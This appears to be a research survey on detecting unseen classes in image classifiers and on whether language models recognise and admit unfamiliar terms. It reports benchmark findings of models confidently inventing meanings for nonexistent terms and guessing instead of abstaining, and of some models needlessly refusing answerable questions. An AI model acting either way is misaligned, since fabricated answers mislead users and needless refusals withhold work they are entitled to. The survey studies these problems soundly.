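Bendale and Boult compared OpenMax with thresholded softmax on a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 80,000 test images included 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did with its best confidence threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax would probably accept an unknown kind of shark, because its logits would resemble those of a known shark.

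OpenMax is now mostly of historical interest. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, call it foundational but say it did not do much better than a good ordinary classifier. The evidence comes from Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, who found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for telling unseen classes from known ones. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, the standard method, which uses the network's confidence, had an AUROC of 0.577, and the best specialized method had reached 0.793. Vaze and colleagues raised the standard method's AUROC to 0.827 just by training the network better, and to 0.830 by also using its largest logit instead of its confidence.

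The largest logit keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the top class a probability of 98.7%, and so do logits of 6, 1 and 1. If images from unseen classes tend to produce low logits for every class, this can show up in the largest logit but not in the probabilities.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation for those low scores. A network learns to detect many features, which might include fur, wheels or a certain curve. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of how active these features are. An object from an unseen class usually has fewer of the features that count toward any known class, so even its largest logit is low. According to this *familiarity hypothesis*, the method detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

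In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, an image from a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, and an image from an unseen class about six. In another network, trained on eight classes such as airplanes, dogs and trains, blurring the main object in each picture showed which features depended on it. Among 857 images from seven unseen classes, the image with the lowest score had a logit about 7.5 points below its usual level for a known class, and 6.2 of those points came from features that normally respond to the object. Across all 857 images, the same group of features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

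The hypothesis also implies that learning more features should help a network detect unseen classes, because more features can then be absent. Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on ten known classes, with or without 80 additional classes, and tested them on ten unseen classes. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten.

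The method should fail when a photograph shows a familiar object next to a new one, because the familiar object keeps the largest logit high. It should also fail on a single new object made up of familiar features, and results on bird species fit this second prediction. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on 100 species and sorted the others by how many visual attributes, such as bill shape and breast color, they shared with the known ones. The AUROC was 0.883 for the least similar species and 0.793 for the rest. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which models tend to mistake new categories for known ones they closely resemble, with high confidence.

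Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) report in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that stronger image encoders can worsen the problem of networks confidently mistaking unseen classes for similar known ones. This need not contradict the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found, since a stronger network could rank unseen classes better on average and still be more confident about the few that look most like its own. Chen and colleagues reduced these confident errors by checking whether there was enough evidence for the particular class the network predicted, rather than applying one threshold to every image.

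### The wrong question

Li and colleagues think the problem with uncertainty-based detectors lies in what a classifier learns. Training teaches it which known label fits an image best. To reject an unseen class, it must tell whether an image comes from outside the known classes, but nothing in the training rewards learning the features needed to do that.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The test for detecting the dogs was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusting for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The network had only needed to separate cats from vehicles, and whatever it used for that applied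 to dogs too.

The overlap doesn't have to make sense to a person. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

A detector can fail because the network's features don't distinguish the unseen class, or because the detector's score doesn't use the features that do. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, separates these cases with an "oracle", a second classifier that learns from labeled examples of both known and unseen classes but has access only to the first network's features. The score is at fault if the oracle succeeds; otherwise, the features are. Garrepalli concluded that both the features and the score needed improvement.

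Li and colleagues built a linear oracle for each of four networks trained on ImageNet. On difficult sets of outside images, even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unseen classes. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible oracle might do better. The detection scores also contributed to the errors. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the distance method's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set of outside images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unseen classes look like.

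In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the outside inputs. In practice, detectors often do much better than chance but still miss many outside inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of outside images, with the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of known images. On average, the networks also accepted 66.5% of the outside images.

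### Why the usual remedies fall short

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data from the known classes, even when those data leave out a class. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier on airplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting images outside those classes as the training set grew.

*Outlier exposure* adds outside images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved the detection of most kinds of unseen class, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used in training. It also reduced accuracy on known classes by more than 10% when the images were noisy, blurred or from other collections.

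An engineer could instead add an "unseen" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. The network then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In effect, "unseen" meant "similar to a cup or a skyscraper". Adding the class works when the engineer can predict what will turn up, as in a factory with a few common defects. It is less useful for a self-driving car, which may encounter a different unexpected object each time.

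Larger networks with more varied training learn more features. ResNet-50, a standard network, accepted 80.4% of images from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000 when the threshold on its largest logit let through 95% of known images. The largest model in the comparison, which was trained on internet-scale data, accepted 44.8%. The oracle for that model still had an error of more than five percentage points, and the best practical method did considerably worse than the oracle.

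A generative model learns how probable an image is as well as which label fits, but an improbable image isn't necessarily from a new class. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign every dog a lower probability than any cat. Whether a new breed counts as a new class depends on what the user wants to detect, which can't be determined from the probabilities of the images.

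### What the last layer discards

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that existing methods depend on familiar features, but they argue that networks contain information those methods ignore. To calculate a logit, a network multiplies each feature by a class-specific weight, and many of these weights are close to zero. If the class "teapot" gives almost no weight to a feature for feathers, a feathered object with a spout and a handle would get nearly the same teapot score as a real teapot, even though the feathers clearly activated that feature.

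The COSTARR method compares an image's features, before and after weighting, with their averages for the predicted class. It multiplies the resulting similarity by the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unseen images that the network most confidently mistook for them. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

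They also tested COSTARR on NINCO, a set of images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method both labels images of known classes correctly and rejects images of unseen ones. With a large recent network, COSTARR scored 0.812, compared with 0.784 for the previous best method and 0.760 for plain confidence. A version that used only the original features scored 0.809, and one that used only the weighted features scored 0.807, so combining them added very little for this network. Combining them helped more with the older ResNet-50, where the full method scored 0.699, the original features alone 0.681 and the weighted features alone 0.365.

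These results show that a detector can use features that are present but unexpected, so the familiarity hypothesis describes common scoring methods, not a limit on every possible method. However, the network must already have learned those features. A network trained on 1,000 classes probably learned about feathers from its bird classes. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had hardly any features that distinguished dogs from cats, so a better scoring method would not have helped much.

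Some published failures are also less serious than they look, because a network may be right to accept some of the "unseen" images. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit which found that more than 40% of the images in one common set overlap with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues used that set for their largest test. The figure was 20% for a collection of textures that Li and colleagues used.

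A detector can also look better than it is when its earlier training included some of the "unseen" classes. Vaze and colleagues found that one network rejected unseen classes better than its accuracy would predict, but it had trained on some of those classes before its final training on the 1,000 known ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar jump in performance for networks with the same kind of early training. These networks have the concept, and the class is missing only from their list of labels, like the correct answers that researchers removed from the multiple-choice questions about videos.

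Results for vision-language models are hard to interpret because it is often unclear which concepts appeared in their training data. These models learn from images paired with text, so they can compare an image with any phrase instead of a fixed list of classes. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on 30,752 images covering 560 concept phrases. All 37 recognized fewer concepts on a harder subset of the images, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Models that improved overall did not improve in every category. So even very broad training leaves gaps. However, the benchmark measures only whether a model recognizes a concept, so it doesn't show whether the model's output indicates when it has failed to do so.

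### Unfamiliar features or a missing concept?

If a classifier rejects images based on familiar features, rejection should depend on which features it detects in an image and not on whether it has learned the concept.

| Image | Has the network learned the class? | Familiar features | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a known class | Yes | Many | Accepted |
| Blurred or partly hidden object from a known class | Yes | Few | Rejected |
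| New class unlike the known ones | No | Few | Rejected |
| New class that resembles a known one | No | Many | Accepted |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, because both images are unfamiliar but only one involves a missing concept. Dietterich and Guyer made this comparison with their network trained on eight classes. The largest logit distinguished clear images of known classes from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of 0.671. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.540, close to chance.

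Li and colleagues found something similar with sharp photographs. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several known classes, which makes a network's choice of label uncertain. Confidence-based scores separated these pictures from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. The scores for the two groups were much alike, even though the networks had learned every class in the first group.

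The evidence from image classifiers therefore supports the weaker interpretation, that a rejection shows only that an image has too few of the features the network expects or, with a method like COSTARR, too many that it doesn't expect. A missing concept can cause this, but so can blur, clutter and poor lighting. A classifier may also accept an image of something it has no concept for, as happened with the dogs.

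Rejection can still be useful when it isn't specific to unseen classes. In Bendale and Boult's plan for *open-world recognition*, the system collects the images it rejects, people sort them and label the new classes, and the system then learns those classes. The people can easily set aside a blurred picture of a dog, but they never see images of new classes that the system accepted as familiar.

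## Does a language model register internally that a term is unfamiliar?

A language model may be better able than an image classifier to detect a missing concept, because the concept often appears in its input as an unfamiliar word. The model's internal activity could reflect that the word is unfamiliar even if its answer does not.

### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models of the time to predict how often they would answer a question correctly. Each model answered every trivia question 30 times. If 20 of its answers were right, the correct prediction for that question was two-thirds. The researchers added an output to the network and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to make this prediction from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), the probability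 that "I know".

P(IK) from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on new trivia questions. It also changed with information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had not included such articles.

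P(IK) was less reliable on other kinds of questions. The table gives its AUROC for separating questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest.

| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
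| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the story passages, including those it could complete. Training on more varied data helped, even on the math word problems, which neither training set included. A question that involves a missing concept may also differ from anything the predictor was trained on, and its scores are least reliable on such questions.

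### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used *sparse autoencoders* to look for signals that Google's Gemma 2 models develop without being trained to predict their own success. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild that list by adding together a few directions from a very large set. Because only a few are active at a time, a direction often corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic.

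The search for directions that track unfamiliar names had four steps:

1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counts as known if the model gets at least two facts right and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. Discard the rest.
2. Record which directions are active at the last token of each name.
3. For each direction, calculate how much more often it is active on unknown names than on known ones.
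4. Choose the direction with the best score on its worst type of name, leaving out any that often respond to ordinary text.

Reversing the subtraction in the same procedure gives a direction for known names. The directions that generalized best across the four types were in the middle layers. The "unknown" direction responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and to slightly altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". It was more active on songs released after the model's training data ended.

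To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activity as it processed a question. In the smaller Gemma model, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction could make the model invent an answer, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown that the unmodified model had declined to answer.

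On average, though, steering with the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, and all the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also about twice the size of the model's ordinary activity, so it is limited evidence of what the direction normally does. The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which is better evidence about normal operation.

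The researchers found the directions in the version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Training Gemma as an assistant apparently taught it to refuse based on a signal it already had. This would also explain why GPT-2, which had no such training, did not hedge more on unfamiliar questions even though its perplexity was higher on invented history.

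### A refusal that is on by default

In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers correctly when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it doesn't name a sport for "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to it. The internal features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name suppresses them, while an unfamiliar one leaves them active.

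When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that succeeded had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The circuit therefore only partly explains when the model refuses.

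A default refusal could in principle cover missing concepts, because the model only has to find nothing familiar and doesn't need to represent the concept it lacks. But something familiar can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks what it needs to answer, a weakness shared by image classifiers that look for familiar features. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It recognized him but couldn't recall one of his papers. The features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer.

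A question that depends on a missing concept but mentions only familiar things would probably have the same effect. In the drug example, a question about age, weight, diagnosis and dose contains no unfamiliar word that could keep the refusal in place.

### When the signal does not stop the answer

A model's internal activity can also indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model doesn't refuse to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. A model gives a score to every possible first token of its reply. The researchers took the highest score for a token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", to get a margin. A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did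 in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and datasets. Yet the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Both results can hold because AUROC measures only ranking. Unanswerable questions tended to have lower margins than answerable ones, but many were still above zero.

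To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each *attention head*, which moves information between tokens, and each *MLP sublayer*, which processes tokens one at a time. An open gate passes on the component's full output, and a closed gate blocks it. They then adjusted the gates in three stages:

1. Set the gates so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
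2. Starting from those settings, continue while pushing every gate to open.
3. Return to the settings from the first stage and continue while pushing every gate to close.

Most gates open or close as they are pushed. The researchers call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open when pushed to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed when pushed to open. These two kinds of component form the "circuit", which made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The labels reflect how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a commitment-promoting component may not push toward an answer every time.

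Components that promoted commitment tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the lean toward answering. Even when the researchers amplified the later components 1,000-fold, the models leaned toward answering about as many unanswerable questions as before. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin. The circuit therefore contains information about answerability that is partly lost by the time the model chooses its first word.

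Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have a similar gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five such models on unanswerable math problems, such as ones missing a necessary condition. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell these problems from answerable ones, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy, but the models still often gave an answer.

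Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct, even from models that went on to answer. These explanations are weaker evidence than the classifier's accuracy, because the request reveals that something is wrong with the problem.

### The model's own gaps, or just hard questions?

A score can predict a model's errors without reflecting what that particular model knows. Suppose a model gets 90% of science questions right and 20% of history questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A score based only on the topic would separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, almost as high as P(IK)'s on trivia.

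Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that existing methods for predicting errors rely heavily on shortcuts in the question. One is the question's format, since a guess between two options is right half the time. They also criticize SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models know what they don't know. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what the model knows about mountains, so recognizing such questions takes reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge. The same objection applies to one of the three datasets Nguyen and colleagues used, which consists of questions with no definitive answer.

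A fairer test compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes this comparison as a standard for introspection. A model with real access to its own state should be able to describe that state better than a second model that has only the outside information available to both.

In most comparisons, a model has little or no advantage over other models in predicting its own errors. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned models to judge whether answers were correct. Mistral 7B learned to predict LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

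In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so the judge could learn only which questions the original model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as a classifier trained on that model's internal activity, but much worse than a judge trained on the real answers. Much of the judge's performance therefore seems to come from knowing which questions are difficult, but checking the answer also helps.

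Another possible explanation for Mistral's success is that it knew more of the right answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by hiding the answers. Given only the questions, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were about equally good at predicting which ones Qwen would get right, and the same was true for predicting which ones Llama would get right.

But these comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models often fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's failure will usually predict the other's too. To remove this overlap, they trained classifiers on all the questions but tested them only where one model was right and the other wrong. Classifiers that used a model's own internal activity now did about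 5% better than those that used another model's on factual questions, but no better on math problems.

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar gap in 2022 with two models trained on different data. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only the other model answered correctly. So models seem to have some internal information about their factual knowledge, but much of what predicts their errors comes from the question.

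Even the model-specific part may show only whether the model has recalled something, true or false. Ashuach and colleagues cite *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) for the finding that a model's internal state looks the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it answers correctly. This would make missing concepts harder to detect, because a model that substitutes the nearest concept it has also retrieves something. Its internal state might look the same as if it knew the missing concept.

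Models also don't fully use the information they contain. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a test in which a classifier trained on one model's internal activity separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85. The model scored 0.74 when it judged for itself whether its answers were true. Evidence on whether models can predict their own behavior more generally is mixed. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same behavior, though mostly in simple settings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models shown a record of their own past behavior predicted their results on new tests with an average correlation of only 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same records.

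### Which of these tests involve a missing concept?

Almost none of them do. Gemma lacks facts about Wilson Brown, but it has the concept of a basketball player.

| Evidence | What was missing | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, trivia | Particular facts | Mostly unknown members of known kinds |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Facts about players, films, cities and songs | Unknown members of known kinds |
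| Circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Facts about named people | Unknown members of known kinds |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A definitive answer, or the text that contains it | Unanswerable question or missing input |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly conditions needed to solve a problem | Missing input, among other flaws |
| *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, history | Events that never happened | Unknown members of known kinds |
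| The same work, modern inventions | The idea of the internet or Bitcoin | Missing concept |

The last row is possible because the researchers trained a model from scratch only on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century. The training texts contained no English letters or Arabic numerals, and nothing in them could have taught the model what the internet is.

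The main experiment used 92 history prompts of each type. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for fabricated ones, or 2.39 times as high. It rose to 132.8 when a prompt attached a fictional act to a real event. In one example, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, a real event, and presents the court with the art of flying, a fictional act. Perplexity can therefore rise sharply when every concept in a sentence is familiar and only the combination is new.

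The model's answers did not reflect this. It expressed doubt at a rate of 3.5% on unfamiliar questions and 8.3% on familiar ones. The researchers attribute this to the style of the training texts, in which an official may say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. They treat the difference as only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

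When asked about modern inventions, the model wrote fluent nonsense. It explained Bitcoin in terms of the jade used in ancient court rituals, and the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing trial manufacture. Its perplexity averaged 570 on prompts about modern concepts, compared with 229 on ordinary classical ones, but the relative increase was about the same for fabricated history. On English text, which is in a script the model had never seen, perplexity was 28,129.

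Testing this requires comparing a question about a missing concept with an equally strange question made of familiar concepts. Four of the published prompts come close to that comparison.

| Prompt | Does the model have the concepts? | Stock question-and-answer frame? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the internet? | No | No | 4,304 |
| Can water burn? | Yes | No | 2,420 |
| What is artificial intelligence? | No | Yes | 65 |
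| Can a cat be emperor? | Yes | Yes | 67 |

The last two prompts begin with "Someone asked" and end with "The answer:", a familiar pattern in classical texts. Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, so a few predictable words can lower it a great deal. In these examples, the frame affected perplexity far more than whether the model had the concept. Four prompts are too few to estimate either effect reliably, but they show that the wording of a question could easily keep perplexity low even when the question contains an unfamiliar term.

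## Do language models say when they do not know a term?

An internal signal that a term is unfamiliar helps users only if it changes the answer. Early tests of models' answers were often poor measures of whether a model lacked a concept. Seo and colleagues argued that SelfAware, released in 2023, tests reading comprehension more than self-knowledge. UnknownBench, released the same year, came closer to testing for missing concepts because it included questions about concepts that do not exist. Researchers have since used both to check whether training a model to abstain carries over to new kinds of question.

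### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented names of events, places and works. They made the terms by joining parts of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", and putting the results into existing terms, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made the names by attaching a distinctive word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any term or name that appeared there.

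The researchers asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another language model judged the replies. Any reply that treated the thing as real without expressing enough doubt counted as an invention.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters invented answers to 16.2% of questions about whether a term exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. So the models often rejected a term when asked whether it existed but accepted it when the question assumed it did. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, but without it the rates still differ, at 10.2% and 22.8%. Across all four types of question, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

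Jung and Gonen tested more models on a sample of about 1,000 terms and 1,200 names. The table shows how often some of these models invented an answer.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Name: does it exist? | Name: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
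| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model in 2025, almost never answered yes when asked whether an invented term existed, but it made up a meaning for about one in three when asked what the terms meant. It did equally badly on both questions when they were about names. The larger Llama model made up more meanings than the smaller one.

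Some of these inventions are less serious than the count suggests. Someone who knows that levamisole is a drug could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis", one of the terms, to mean a skin inflammation that the drug causes. Jung and Gonen counted such a guess as abstaining if the model hedged it and as an invention if the model stated it plainly. The names, like the unknown athletes in earlier studies, are unknown members of known kinds. A model asked about the "Delta Air train crash" has the concept of a train crash, so the names test something other than a missing concept.

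### Caution about real terms

Jung and Gonen also asked about common real terms, because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on invented ones. Many models refused far more often when the term was invented. However, the three that did so most reliably (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to refuse more questions about real terms, so part of their success may come from a general tendency to refuse.

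Some refusals to answer questions about real terms were probably correct. The questions came from fixed templates, and "Where was it discovered?" has no good answer for many scientific terms. When models declined to answer questions about common terms, they often said that the question did not apply, without expressing doubt that the term was real.

Jung and Gonen also propose using invented terms as a stand-in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, refusal rates for invented items correlated more strongly with those for rare items (0.755) than with those for common items (0.322). Rare items were those that occurred at most 15 times in the text collection.

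This supports using invented terms to predict which models will refuse rare terms more often, but it does not show that the rates are equal. If three models refused 80%, 60% and 40% of invented terms but only 40%, 30% and 20% of rare ones, the correlation would still be perfect. The comparison also does not measure whether the models' answers about rare terms were right. An invented term is a fair substitute for a real term that a model has never encountered, since the model has learned nothing about either. But a model may have partly learned a term that occurs a dozen times, so answering may be the right response.

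### Four reasons not to know

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions, called EHQ-3000, with 750 of each of these kinds:

- questions about invented people, organizations, places, works and scientific concepts
- questions about events after the end of the models' training data
- questions about true but obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer

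Fourteen models were tested on the questions in August 2026, with reasoning turned off. Each model's score was weighted 30% for declining or hedging, 45% for avoiding flatly false answers, and 25% for calibration on the questions it did answer. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Software labeled the responses. People checked a sample of 560 and found that the software's estimate of how often models declined or hedged was about 14 percentage points too low. The models ranked in a similar order in the checked sample, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

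Models that declined or hedged more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 86% of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini on only 28%, yet GPT-5.4-mini had a slightly better calibration score (0.63 against 0.58). Across the 14 models, the correlation between calibration and the rate of declining or hedging was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so a moderate link is still possible.

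Models' scores on invented things did not predict their scores on documents with the answer removed. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on the documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first and eleventh. The correlation was −0.14, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.31. If a single tendency toward caution caused all refusals, the two scores should rise together, so this is weak evidence that models handle a missing input differently from an unfamiliar name. It is weak partly because the models differed least on the documents, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

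The documents were also a good test of whether models refused selectively. In a matched comparison, models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the answer was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when the researchers put it back. The invented things had no matched comparison, so models could score high on them either by recognizing unfamiliar names or by being cautious about every name. Only 150 of the 3,000 questions concern invented scientific concepts, the group closest to a missing concept.

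### Why models guess

Training can make a model both more accurate and less willing to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as ones with false premises or missing details. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were made from. They did worse even on math and science, often by making up the missing details. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, much like the models that Liu and colleagues interrupted.

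The 24% figure comes from only two models, both from early 2025, and later results are mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave Qwen3 14B standard training in mathematical reasoning and tested it on the same benchmark. They measured F1, which here rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions and penalizes needless refusals. When the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, the training lowered its score from 70.2 to 64.7. Without that instruction, the training raised it from 54.2 to 60.8. The raw model they started from had not yet learned to follow instructions, so this comparison does not directly contradict the earlier one. Results for the newer models in EHQ-3000 cannot settle the matter because Şenol and colleagues excluded any response that used reasoning.

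Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a guess with any chance of being right raises a model's expected score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains on those 30 and 73 on average if it guesses.

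They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points. The model that guesses now expects 73 − 27 × 3 = −8 points, while the one that abstains still gets 70.

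This grading scheme applies Chow's rule, so it too depends on accurate confidence. A model that mistakes an invented term for a real one and is 90% confident in its definition would still answer.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) provides some direct evidence that training incentives affect whether a model refuses to answer. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, refused 68.1% of unanswerable test questions. Trained without the unanswerable questions, it refused only 4.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions was about ten percentage points higher.

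### What training to abstain achieves

Liang and colleagues rewarded their model for explaining its refusals. It received 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if a second model judged that the response correctly identified what was missing. It lost a point for refusing an answerable question.

| Version of the model | Refuses unanswerable questions | Also explains what is missing | Refuses answerable questions |
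|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Before training, with five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| After training | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |
| After training with no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% |

Before training, the model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Adding five examples to the prompt, without any training, produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the model could already recognize many unanswerable questions but did not respond in the required way. Without the penalty (last row), the model identified more unanswerable questions but also refused over a third of those it should have answered.

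The gains were smaller on tests whose questions came from other sources. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one such test and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware.
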